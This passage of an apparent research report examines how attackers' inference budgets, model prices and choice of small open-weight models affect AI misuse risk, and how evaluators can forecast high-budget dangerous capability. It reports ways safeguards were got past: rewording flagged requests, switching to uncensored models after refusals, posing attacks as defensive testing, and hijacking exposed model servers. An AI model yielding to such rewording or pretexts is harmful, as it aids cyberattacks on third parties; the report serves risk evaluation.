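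Zhu's first version, from August 2026, also reported a result for the price of a completed task. The revised version withdraws it because the token counts came from a single measurement that Zhu had applied to earlier months. Those data can't show whether that price rose or fell, so they don't contradict Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate.

The same data can also support the view that costs are rising. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the newest frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes higher costs per task to longer tasks and estimates that frontier models complete tasks at the edge of their ability for about 3% of what a human would cost. At that price, two attempts are cheap, but an attacker who needed a hundred would pay about three times what a human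 expert would cost, if one were willing to do the work.

### What a price fall does to a fixed budget

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds to Ord's argument that high running costs will last. It estimates that the cost of a given capability falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year, so a task that costs $50,000 today could cost $5,000 in a year and $500 in two. In one example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 but only 5 million with a newer model that December. The newer model's price per token was higher, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months.

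If an attacker has a fixed budget B, an attempt costs c at release and prices fall by a factor of r each year, then after t years:

attempts = (B ÷ c) × r^t

The table applies this to an attacker with $1,000 and a model that costs $10 per attempt at release. The percentages are the chance of at least one success if each attempt succeeds 0.01% of the time.

| Years after release | Prices fall tenfold a year | Prices fall 40% a year | Prices fall 7% a year |
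|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 attempts (1%) | 100 attempts (1%) | 100 attempts (1%) |
| 1 | 1,000 attempts (10%) | 167 attempts (1.7%) | 108 attempts (1.1%) |
| 2 | 10,000 attempts (63%) | 278 attempts (2.7%) | 116 attempts (1.2%) |
| 3 | 100,000 attempts (over 99.9%) | 463 attempts (4.5%) | 124 attempts (1.2%) |

Suppose an attacker has $1,000 and an assessor wants a test to cover the next three years. If the assessor expects the price of an attempt to fall tenfold each year, the test would have to assume a budget of $1 million at today's prices. If the price falls 40% a year, the budget would be about $4,600, and if it falls 7% a year, about $1,240.

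For a model whose weights are already public, the slow rates are more realistic, because most of the tenfold fall comes from switching to newer models. Zhu's 7% is the closest measure of the fall for an unchanged model, but it is based on advertised prices, which hosts may leave unchanged while their costs fall. People may also publish better agent software or further-trained versions of the model, which would reduce the number of tokens needed.

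Prices for the same model can also rise. According to Apidog's *DeepSeek V4-Pro 75% Price Cut Is Now Permanent* (2026), DeepSeek announced in May that V4-Pro would stay at a quarter of its launch price, which implies that a million output tokens cost $3.48 at launch and $0.87 after the cut. By August, the peak price for an updated version was $3.96, so an assessor who had expected prices to keep falling after the May cut would have been wrong.

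The tenfold rate is more useful for predicting what attackers could do with all the small models that will exist in three years. But Epoch AI warns that the fall might slow, because below some size a model is probably too small to be a capable agent however developers train it. For a decision about one release, a 40% yearly fall is a cautious assumption. Under that assumption, accounting for an attacker with $1,000 means spending less than $5,000 to test the model on each dangerous task.

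## When a small model is the attacker's best choice

An attacker with enough money for thousands of attempts with a small model is sometimes better off using it than buying fewer attempts with a stronger one. The small model can be better value, and some attackers have reasons unrelated to price for avoiding the stronger model. If attackers always chose the stronger model, the marginal-risk argument would be right, and a small model's performance on a large budget would matter little.

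### The break-even success rate

Each success costs (m + v) ÷ p on average, where m is the cost of running the model once, v the cost of checking the result and p the chance of success. The cheaper model gives more successes for the money if its success rate is at least this share of the stronger model's:

break-even share = (m of the cheaper model + v) ÷ (m of the stronger model + v)

At the July 2026 prices AISI used, a long run on its cyber range cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. If checking is free, DeepSeek V4-Pro costs less per successful run as long as it succeeds more than 1/71 as often as Opus. If each run also needs $50 of checking, that threshold rises to about 38%.

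| Checking cost per run | Total per run, cheaper model | Total per run, stronger model | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.19 | $85 | 1.4% |
| $1 | $2.19 | $86 | 2.5% |
| $10 | $11.19 | $95 | 12% |
| $50 | $51.19 | $135 | 38% |
| $500 | $501.19 | $585 | 86% |

Once checking costs $50, the price of the cheaper model hardly matters, because even a free model would have to succeed 37% as often as the stronger one to break even. DeepSeek's price rise in August roughly tripled the cost of an off-peak run. This raises the break-even ratio from 1/71 to about 1/23 if checking is free, but only from 38% to 40% if checking costs $50.

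A small model isn't always cheap to run, either. The same 100 million tokens could cost from $2.50 to $125 on a rented H100, depending on how much repeated text the card can reuse. At the top of that range, the small model costs more than Opus. On a graphics card the attacker already owns, the electricity would cost between about $0.28 and $14. The small model would then have to succeed between 0.3% and 16% as often as Opus, if checking is free.

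The formula applies only if the attacker can keep trying. If the stronger model succeeds half the time and the cheaper one 5% of the time, a success costs $170 with the stronger model and about $24 with the cheaper one, before any checking. An attacker with only one chance at a valuable target would still pay the $85 for an attempt with the stronger model. The lower price also doesn't help if the cheaper model can't do the task at all.

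### How far open models trail on cyber tasks

AISI's July 2026 comparison gives some idea of the success rates to put into the formula. AISI tested two open-weight models on 70 narrow tasks, each covering a specific cyber skill, with five attempts per task. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When two models succeed equally often, the cheaper one is the better choice for an attacker, regardless of how much checking costs.

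The open models were further behind on long attacks. In The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been among the best cyber models. AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

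AISI gives less weight to the long attacks because it has few cyber ranges and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. It also made no special effort to bring out the open models' best performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. But the lag measures how long open models took to match older closed ones. An attacker choosing a model in July 2026 would compare GLM-5.2 with the best closed model they could get. Two closed models from April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps AISI has seen.

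Kimi K3, a stronger open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out the same month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, where the attacker can run any code they like on the target. The leading closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

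In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading closed models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it a way in.

On these results, Kimi K3 completes the attack about a seventh as often as the best closed model. If checking were free, Kimi K3 would be cheaper per completed attack as long as each run cost less than a seventh as much. If checking costs $50 per run, and assuming a run with the closed model costs $85, a completed attack would cost $193 with the closed model and $500 with Kimi K3, even if Kimi K3 were free to run. But one success in ten runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%,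 so more runs could easily change this comparison.

The zero on ExploitBench doesn't rule out a low success rate either, since a model with a 1% chance of gaining full control in each of 41 attempts would fail all of them about 66% of the time.

UK AISI and CAISI measured the closed models' full ability by switching off their system-level safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't do. Safeguards can make a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol refused to continue in most of its attempts at Kassianik and colleagues' hacking puzzles until OpenAI verified the researchers' account, so an unverified customer would have done better with GLM 4.7 Flash, one of the weakest models in the study. But other frontier models in the study refused much less, and an attacker could have used one of those instead. In the joint assessment, Kimi K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

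### From very large models to small ones

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. That is 70 times this report's upper limit for a small model. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, the combined memory of about 18 H100 cards. The four-to-seven-month lag therefore applies to open models that few people can run privately.

Small models are probably further behind, especially on long attacks, because small differences in skill add up over many steps. The table shows three hypothetical models that each get one try at every step of a 32-step attack.

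| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 | Share of the best model's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 52% | 100% |
| 90% | 3.4% | 6.5% |
| 80% | 0.08% | 0.15% |

On a single step, the 80% model succeeds 82% as often as the best one, so it is the better buy at DeepSeek's and Opus's prices even with $50 of checking. Over the whole attack, it succeeds only 0.15% as often, so it wouldn't be worth using even if checking were free, though the 90% model would be. Real agents can often retry a step, which helps the weaker models, but they can also get stuck.

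A small model is most likely to be the attacker's best choice for short tasks whose results software can check. In most scenarios, an assessor could assume that the attacker would use a stronger model for long attacks, unless the small model completes at least some of them when tested.

### Small models and the Mythos vulnerabilities

Finding software flaws involves many short tasks of this kind. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, then available only to selected organisations, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Two days later AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws, was already updating a test of whether much cheaper models could recognise the same flaws. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how AISLE extracted the relevant code for each flaw, added some context, and asked each model to assess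 it in a single request without tools.

All eight models found the flaw that Anthropic had featured most prominently, in the operating system FreeBSD. They included gpt-oss-20b, which uses 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The models' results differed much more on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. AISLE also reran the FreeBSD test on six of the models, giving each the original code and the repaired code three times.

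| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Recognised the repaired code as safe | AISLE's grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1 of 1 | Not tested | B+ |
| gpt-oss-120b (not small) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |

The main criticism is that AISLE had already done the hardest part, which was narrowing the search. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the models' task to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. Fort had said much the same in the original post, writing that the tests do not show open models discovering and exploiting a flaw from start to finish. Fort argues that well-designed software can narrow the search before a model sees the code. That may be true, but this experiment didn't test it, and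 AISLE sells such software.

The other criticism is that the models raise too many false alarms. Across the six models, 12 of the 18 answers about the repaired code reported a flaw that wasn't there. If one piece of code in a thousand has a real flaw, and the models wrongly flag two-thirds of the rest, they will raise about 670 false alarms for each real flaw. Paying an expert $100 an hour to spend half an hour on each false alarm would cost about $33,000 per real flaw. The real false-alarm rate is probably lower, because ordinary code looks much less like the faulty function than the repaired version does.

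False alarms matter much less if a program can check them by trying to trigger the flaw on a private copy. At $0.11 per million tokens, gpt-oss-20b could read 10 million tokens of source code 100 times for $110. Fort similarly argues that defenders can make up for cheap models' weaker reasoning by using them to look everywhere. An attacker could do the same, then pay for a stronger model to turn the confirmed flaws into working attacks. None of the models AISLE tested came up with the method Mythos used to make its FreeBSD attack work, though several proposed alternatives that AISLE did not try.

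AISLE's experiment doesn't measure the effect of a large inference budget, since each model had at most three runs. gpt-oss-20b found the FreeBSD flaw every time, so repeating the request would add nothing. Nobody knows whether Qwen3 32B, which declared the OpenBSD code safe, would find the flaw at least once in 100 tries.

### Reasons to accept a weaker model

Developers of closed models can see what their users ask for. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described an Iranian state-sponsored group that asked Gemini for help with a script. The script contained the address of the group's control server and its encryption key, and Google used them to disrupt the group's campaign. If the group had used a model on its own machine, Google would not have received the script.

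Developers can also close accounts. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) at New York University built an experimental ransomware program (malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment). They tested it only with open-weight models, partly because cloud providers block malicious requests and may revoke the user's access.

The risk of exposure can go into the formula as another cost. If each run on a hosted model has a probability q of exposing the attacker, and the attacker would pay L to avoid that, then:

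cost per success = (m + v + q × L) ÷ p

Suppose each hosted run has a 1% chance (q) of getting the attacker caught, and the attacker would pay $100,000 to stay out of prison. That risk adds $1,000 to the expected cost of each hosted run. If checking each run costs $50, a private model that costs $1.19 to run breaks even with an $85 hosted model when it succeeds 4.5% as often, compared with 38% if there were no risk of being caught. If the attacker would lose only $5,000 by being caught, the break-even is 28%.

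In ordinary hacking, q may be very low. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker with limited skills who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged a total of ten requests, and the hacker got past every flag by rewording the request. For biological weapons, q is probably higher. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* says that Anthropic banned and reported accounts after finding that people had used Claude in ways that could support developing such weapons.

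A downloaded model also stays available. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign, so it disabled the models for everyone. Such an order can't disable a copy on an attacker's own computer, which also runs without an internet connection and at a predictable cost. An attacker who plans to leave an agent running for months may care more about knowing the cost in advance than about getting the most successes per dollar.

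Offline use is less practical for malware that has to run on a victim's machine. The Hacker News (2025), citing the security company ESET, reports that the model files take up several gigabytes. The malware would therefore more likely connect to a model on a remote server. Defenders can look for that connection, and Raz and colleagues recommend that organisations control which AI services their machines can contact.

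### Stolen access to stronger models

Attackers who want a strong model without paying for it or using their own name can steal access. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes automated systems that register new accounts, exploit free trials and hide who is using a model. This is some evidence that account bans make extra work for attackers, but it also suggests that many of them would rather evade the bans than use a weaker model.

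Others look for model servers left open to the internet. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes a decoy server that the security company Symantec set up to attract them. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests during the monitoring period, mostly from people looking for exposed models or trying stolen access keys. One group sent it complete instructions for an agent that would run for up to 100,000 steps, finding targets, breaking into them and stealing data without asking a human for approval. Few attackers would pay for a run that long themselves, but on a hijacked server the owner would pay for it.

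If stolen access makes a strong model free, a small local model is no longer cheaper. It would have to succeed at least as often as the stolen model to be better value. It would still be more private. The group in Symantec's example sent its entire plan to the people trying to catch it. Many of the exposed servers probably run open-weight models, so an attacker who steals access to one may get nothing better than they could download.

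### What attackers have used so far

Most documented misuse has involved closed models, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. The best-known cases with open models involve two small ones, though neither ran on the victim's machine.

| Case | Model | Where it ran | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug, July 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, small and open | A hosting service, probably with stolen access | Used against Ukrainian government bodies |
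| PromptLock, August 2025 | gpt-oss-20b, small and open | A server separate from the victim's machine | A university prototype, not seen in real attacks |
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | Anthropic's coding agent, closed | Anthropic's service | A few break-ins among about 30 targets |
| The hacker Uren describes, reported June 2026 | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, closed | Their developers' services | At least 14 companies hacked |

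LameHug is a program that steals documents. Security Affairs' *LameHug* reports that Ukraine's computer emergency team found it in emails that appeared to come from a ministry, and linked it with moderate confidence to the Russian state group APT28. The program prompted a language model to write short commands for collecting system information and copying files, then ran the commands without checking them. Google Threat Intelligence Group called LameHug the first malware it had seen query a language model in a live operation.

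LameHug uses the same model that Wei and colleagues measured on repeated attempts at hacking puzzles. APT28 used it for something much easier, which needed only a few short requests. States may therefore choose a small model even when they could afford almost any other. But because the task needed so little computing, an assessor would have learned nothing about it from a test with a large inference budget.

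When ESET found PromptLock in August 2025, it looked like the first ransomware to use AI in this way. The New York University team then identified it as their own prototype (Security Boulevard, *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware*, 2025). Each run used about 23,000 tokens, which Raz and colleagues price at about $0.70 with GPT-5 and close to nothing with a small open model. They found that both small and large models could do the job. However, the prototype does not cover breaking in, spreading to other machines, or most of the methods that real gangs use to avoid detection.

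The most ambitious campaigns used closed models. In GTG-1002, the Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic detected, the agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The operators had told it it was doing defensive testing. Uren thinks the hacker who attacked 14 companies could now do the same with Qwen 3.6 on a local machine. That is plausible for simple attacks, but Uren cites no test. Small models do poorly on long tasks, which is a reason to doubt that they could replace the agent in GTG-1002.

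Google Threat Intelligence Group has seen the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and test ways of exploiting them. Software can check many of the results, so an attacker could do this kind of work privately with a small model.

Attackers can also switch models partway through a job. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analyses records of attackers' conversations with AI tools that the security company Cisco Talos collected. In one conversation, a model refused a request, so the attacker switched to an uncensored version, which completed the task. A small model without refusals only has to be good enough for the steps that a stronger model won't do. An assessor who compares the two models on the whole attack would miss this use.

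### What threat reports miss

These reports mostly cover misuse that someone could observe. Anthropic and Google can monitor their own services. Biasini relied on files that applications for cloud-based models leave behind, and Symantec saw only people searching for other people's servers. An attacker who runs a small model at home doesn't appear in any of these sources.

Unequal detection rates could greatly distort the count of campaigns. Suppose investigators detect 20% of the campaigns that use hosted models and 1% of those that use local ones. If 95 of 100 known campaigns used hosted models and the other five used local ones, the true totals would be about 475 hosted and 500 local. These detection rates are invented. Nobody knows the true ones, so the scarcity of documented cases with local models is weak evidence that attackers don't use them. Aspen Digital predicts that attackers will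 readily choose downloadable models over closely monitored ones.

Investigators also can't always tell which model an attacker used. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a criminal group's attack on a previously unknown flaw. The code read like a textbook and included an invented severity score, which gave Google high confidence that AI had helped develop the attack. Google didn't think the model was Gemini but couldn't identify it, so a small open-weight model can't be ruled out.

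Files from attackers' own computers would be better evidence. Researchers had a copy of the working files of the person who hacked the 14 companies, so they could see which models the hacker used and how often the models' replies included objections. Similar files from an attacker using a local model could show how many attempts they made, how long they let each one run and how they checked the results.

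## Estimating high-budget performance from affordable tests

Evaluators can rarely make as many attempts at each task as attackers could, so they have to estimate high-budget performance from a smaller test. AISI is developing ways to forecast it from lower-budget runs, but still lists whether this is possible as an open question. Researchers have made the most progress on forecasting the results of repeated short attempts.

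### What a string of failures rules out

If a model fails all n attempts at a task, its true success rate could be zero or merely low. By the usual 95% standard, the highest plausible rate is the one at which n straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 100 failures, that rate is about 3%. At 3%, an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would succeed about 300 times. The same reasoning gives the highest plausible chance that an attacker with k attempts succeeds at least once:

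highest plausible pass@k = 1 − 0.05^(k/n)

| Failed attempts in the test | Highest plausible success rate | Successes in 10,000 attempts at that rate | Highest plausible chance of a success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 2,200 | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 300 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 | 3% |

An evaluator who makes as many attempts as the attacker and sees only failures still can't rule out a 95% chance that the attacker succeeds. If all attempts still fail, ruling out a chance of 50% or more takes about 4.3 times the attacker's number of attempts, and ruling out a chance of 5% or more takes 58 times.

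These are worst cases and make poor forecasts, because most tasks that a model fails 100 times probably have success rates well below 3%. With small models, evaluators can also run tests instead of relying only on forecasts. Wei and colleagues' figures for a 32-billion-parameter model imply that a short attempt costs about three cents, so 10,000 attempts at one hacking puzzle would cost about $300.

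### Why one average misleads

Suppose a model succeeds 2% of the time on half the tasks in a test and never on the other half. Its average success rate is 1%. Putting 1% into the single-task formula gives a pass@100 of 63%, but the true figure is about 43%, because no number of attempts will solve the impossible half. The table compares this test with two others that have the same average.

| Success rates across tasks | 1 attempt | 12 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
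|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every task | 1% | 11% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 2% on half, zero on half | 1% | 11% | 43% | 50% |
| Mostly below 1%, a few much higher | 1% | 11% | 50% | 91% |

With 12 attempts per task, an evaluator could hardly tell these tests apart, even from the results for each task. In all three, about 89% of the tasks would have no successes, 10% or 11% would have one, and 1% or fewer would have more than one.

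When tasks differ in difficulty, the single-task formula overestimates how many a persistent attacker would solve. The average is also a poor guide to any particular task. In the second test, an attacker with 100 attempts has an 87% chance of solving a task from the solvable half and no chance of solving one from the other half.

### Fitting the spread of success rates

A better forecast starts from how success rates vary across tasks. On any single task, the chance that every attempt fails should shrink exponentially as attempts increase, yet the average over many tasks improves much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examines this difference using small Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems and several models' responses to 159 harmful requests. Each problem or request did follow the exponential pattern, but the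 average improved more slowly because a few extremely hard ones needed a very large number of attempts before one succeeded.

Their result links the two patterns. If the density of tasks with a very low success rate p is

density ≈ C × p^(b − 1)

then after many attempts

share of tasks still unsolved ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

Here C and b depend on the model and test, and Γ(b) is a fixed number for any given b. If b is 1, doubling the attempts halves the unsolved share. If b is 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes ten times as many attempts.

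Attack success rose faster than this on one model in the study, Llama 3 8B. Repeated prompting got past the model's refusals for every request before the budget ran out, so no very hard requests remained to slow the average down.

Schaeffer and colleagues forecast pass@k from a distribution fitted to the tasks' observed success rates. On artificial data where the true value of b was known, their method's error in estimating b was about a tenth that of the usual method, which fits a straight line to the logarithms of the results. The usual method would need 100 to 10,000 times as much computing to be as accurate.

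*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) found faults in both methods. The straight-line fit treats estimates for different numbers of attempts as independent, although they all come from the same data. It also sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. Schaeffer and colleagues' fit consistently predicted too few successes at large k, which is the more dangerous error when judging misuse.

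Kazdan and colleagues assume instead that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, α and β. They choose the values that make the observed counts of successes and failures most likely, then calculate:

predicted pass@k = 1 − average of (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution

The last test in the table above has α = 1 and β = 99, so the prediction simplifies to k ÷ (99 + k).

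They also assign each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, because another attempt at an easy task adds almost nothing to a forecast for large k.

The researchers tested the method on existing data with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in programming, mathematics and getting past refusals. They used an average of one to 100 attempts per problem to predict pass@k for up to 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were closer to the true values than those of the other methods, and for some models the mean squared error was less than a tenth as large.

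In a separate test on artificial data, they predicted pass@1,000 for 64 tasks from 256 attempts in total. The typical error was about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 17 for Schaeffer and colleagues' fit with attempts divided equally among the tasks. But this test favoured the new method, because the artificial success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which is a beta distribution.

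High-budget performance is harder to estimate for small models on dangerous tasks. Kazdan and colleagues found that choosing where to spend attempts helps most when there are a few hard tasks among many easy ones, and helps little when most tasks are hard. A beta distribution also gives every task some chance of success, so the forecast approaches 100% as attempts increase, even if some tasks are impossible.

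### How far the counts can take a forecast

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that a better fitting method can't fully solve this problem. If an evaluator makes n attempts per task, the results determine pass@k only for k up to n. For larger k, except in special cases, different spreads of success rates can produce the same results but imply different forecasts, and adding more tasks doesn't remove this ambiguity.

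One analysis used data from *Large Language Monkeys* to measure the uncertainty in estimating high-budget performance from fewer attempts. If an evaluator made 16 attempts at each of an unlimited number of similar mathematics problems, the share still unsolved after 1,000 attempts would be uncertain by a factor of 183 for Llama 3 8B and over 2,600 for the 70-billion-parameter version. With 64 attempts per problem, the uncertainty would fall to about 3% for both.

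The large factors can exaggerate the practical problem because they apply to the unsolved share. If that share could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1.83%, it is uncertain by a factor of 183, but the model still solves at least 98% of the problems. The ambiguity matters more when many tasks remain unsolved. On competitive programming, the 70-billion-parameter model failed all 10,000 attempts at 87 of 140 problems. Treating those problems as impossible puts the unsolved share after 1,000 attempts at 71%, while allowing them a tiny chance of success puts it at 68%.

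Singh and Singh also checked the beta method on four sets of results. In three, it predicted 4.5% to 29% more failures than the highest plausible value, so it underestimated the models. In the fourth, which used school mathematics problems, it predicted less than 1/85 of the true failures. Nearly all of the true failures came from one problem that the model solved 13 times in 10,000. It solved every other problem more than 20% of the time. The error in the average was only about 0.2 percentage points, but it would matter a lot if that one problem were the dangerous task.

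An evaluator can calculate a range without assuming a particular distribution. If a share u of tasks has no successes after n attempts, the share still unsolved after a larger number of attempts, k, is between u^(k/n) and u. For example, if 60% of tasks are unsolved after 100 attempts, between 0.6% and 60% will be unsolved after 1,000. This range doesn't allow for chance variation in the 60%. Using the full success counts for each task usually gives a narrower range. Singh and Singh recommend reporting measured results, possible ranges and forecasts separately, so that readers can see which figures depend on an assumption.

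When the number of runs is fixed and the concern is a persistent attacker, their result supports making more attempts at fewer tasks. Testing fewer tasks makes it more likely that the one that matters is left out.

### Rare answers among many prompts

Attackers can also vary the request instead of repeating it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied how the most effective of many prompts improves as the number of prompts grows. For each prompt, they measured the probability p that the model would produce a particular harmful answer. Their forecast for the highest probability among n prompts is:

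−ln(highest p) ≈ A × n^(−d)

They fit A and d to the ten most effective prompts in the test. If the best of 100 prompts works 0.001% of the time and the best of 1,000 works 0.01% of the time, the formula predicts about 0.28% for the best of 100,000.

The team, mostly from Anthropic, generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested four Claude models. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Some errors were much larger, since the average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which assumed the transformed probabilities followed a bell curve, was too low 72% of the time.

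Researchers could detect very low probabilities with little compute because a model calculates the probability of each token as it writes. Anyone with access to those probabilities can work out the chance of a known answer without sampling until it appears. This works well for open-weight models, but only when the evaluator knows the exact answer. An agent can usually complete a hacking task in many ways, so evaluators still have to run it to estimate its success rate.

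The experiment also mainly concerns refusals, which attackers can remove from an open-weight model by further training. It relies on the test prompts resembling those attackers will use. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt their prompts to the model's replies.

### Why longer attempts are harder to forecast

These methods all work best when attempts are independent. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude agents that use feedback from earlier failures, because their chance of success changes between attempts.

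In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues look at individual tasks to explain why average success rises smoothly with the logarithm of the tokens in one long attempt. The number of tokens an agent needs for a given task varies fairly little on that logarithmic scale, so its success rate on the task stays near zero, rises over a short range of budgets and then levels off. The average looks smooth because that range differs from task to task.

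If a model makes repeated attempts, each with the same small chance of success, the number needed for a first success varies widely, with the middle 90% of cases spanning a factor of about 58. An early success is therefore quite likely to reveal the ability. Long attempts may give no such warning. A model that usually solves a task within 5 million tokens could fail 100 times in a row if the evaluator always stopped it at 1 million. The 3% upper limit on the success rate calculated from those failures would be correct for attempts of 1 million tokens but useless for longer ones.

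A few short runs can still help compare models. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using 20 runs that stopped at 1 million tokens, whereas the full evaluation requires five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, and they conclude that evaluators will have to keep lengthening runs. An older model's results are also unreliable predictors of a newer model's, since AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

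Forecasts based on the early part of a long run can also be too high. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracks four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It scores them with Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Generating ten times as many independent solutions and keeping the best adds exactly 400 points. At the largest budgets, the agents gained fewer than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. A straight-line extrapolation from their earlier progress would therefore have overestimated them, and an attacker might have done better by starting new attempts instead of continuing.

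The estimate also depends on the choice of curve. METR describes two common patterns. In the first, each tenfold increase in spending adds the same number of points to the score, and in the second, each tenfold increase multiplies the score by the same factor. Suppose a model scores 5% for $1 and 10% for $10. At $10,000, it would score 25% under the first pattern and 80% under the second, and two measurements aren't enough to tell which is right.

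Even a good forecast of average performance may poorly predict performance on a particular task. *EdgeBench* (2026) ran models for 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, three times per task. The averages followed a smooth S-shaped curve. On individual tasks, some models made no progress for hours and then suddenly improved, while others got worse.

Sudden late progress is also a problem for methods that save money by ending unpromising runs. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes software that predicts whether an agent will succeed from its early steps. On three benchmarks, it used far fewer tokens while largely preserving the models' scores and rankings. A wrong prediction matters more in a misuse evaluation, because the rare run that recovers late may be the only evidence that the model can do the task.

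### Cost per success as a stopping rule

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes using the cost per success to relate test results to what attackers can afford. A frontier model solved a cryptography task in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each, or $224 per success. On a task that required moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat tasks like these as practically solved when attackers can retry freely.

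Successful runs on the network task cost $7.15 on average. The model stopped when it reached the goal, while many failed runs continued to the 1,000-turn limit. If every success had come within the first $10, a $10 limit would have reduced the cost per success from $965 to at most $240.

The table shows an invented task on which practically every attempt uses up its limit.

| Limit per attempt | Attempts that succeed | Cost per success |
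|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.1% | $1,000 |
| $2 | 1% | $200 |
| $5 | 4% | $125 |
| $10 | 5% | $200 |
| $50 | 6% | $833 |

The cost per success falls while a higher limit lets more attempts finish, then rises once raising the limit mostly prolongs failures. AISI and Irregular found the same pattern when they tested frontier models on difficult cyber tasks. An evaluator can raise the limit until the cost per success clearly starts to increase, then spend the remaining money on more attempts near the limit where it was lowest. One set of long runs is enough to plot cost per success against the limit, because the evaluator can replay them with lower limits, as Kassianik and colleagues did.

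The lowest point gives the most economical length for an attempt, but not the most an attacker would pay. An attacker with $1,000 could make 200 attempts at $5 each. Someone with only one chance at a valuable target would choose the $50 limit, because it raises the chance of success from 4% to 6%, even though each success costs nearly seven times as much on average.

Evaluators should draw a separate curve for each task. Suppose a model can't solve a task for less than $20 but solves it 10% of the time with a limit of $50 per attempt. A success costs about $500, which many attackers could pay. An evaluator who stopped at $10 because of another task's curve would record this task as one the model can't do.

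The curve is also unreliable when successes are rare. A success rate of 4.16% could come from one success in 24 runs. In that case, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success from about $190 to $38,000.

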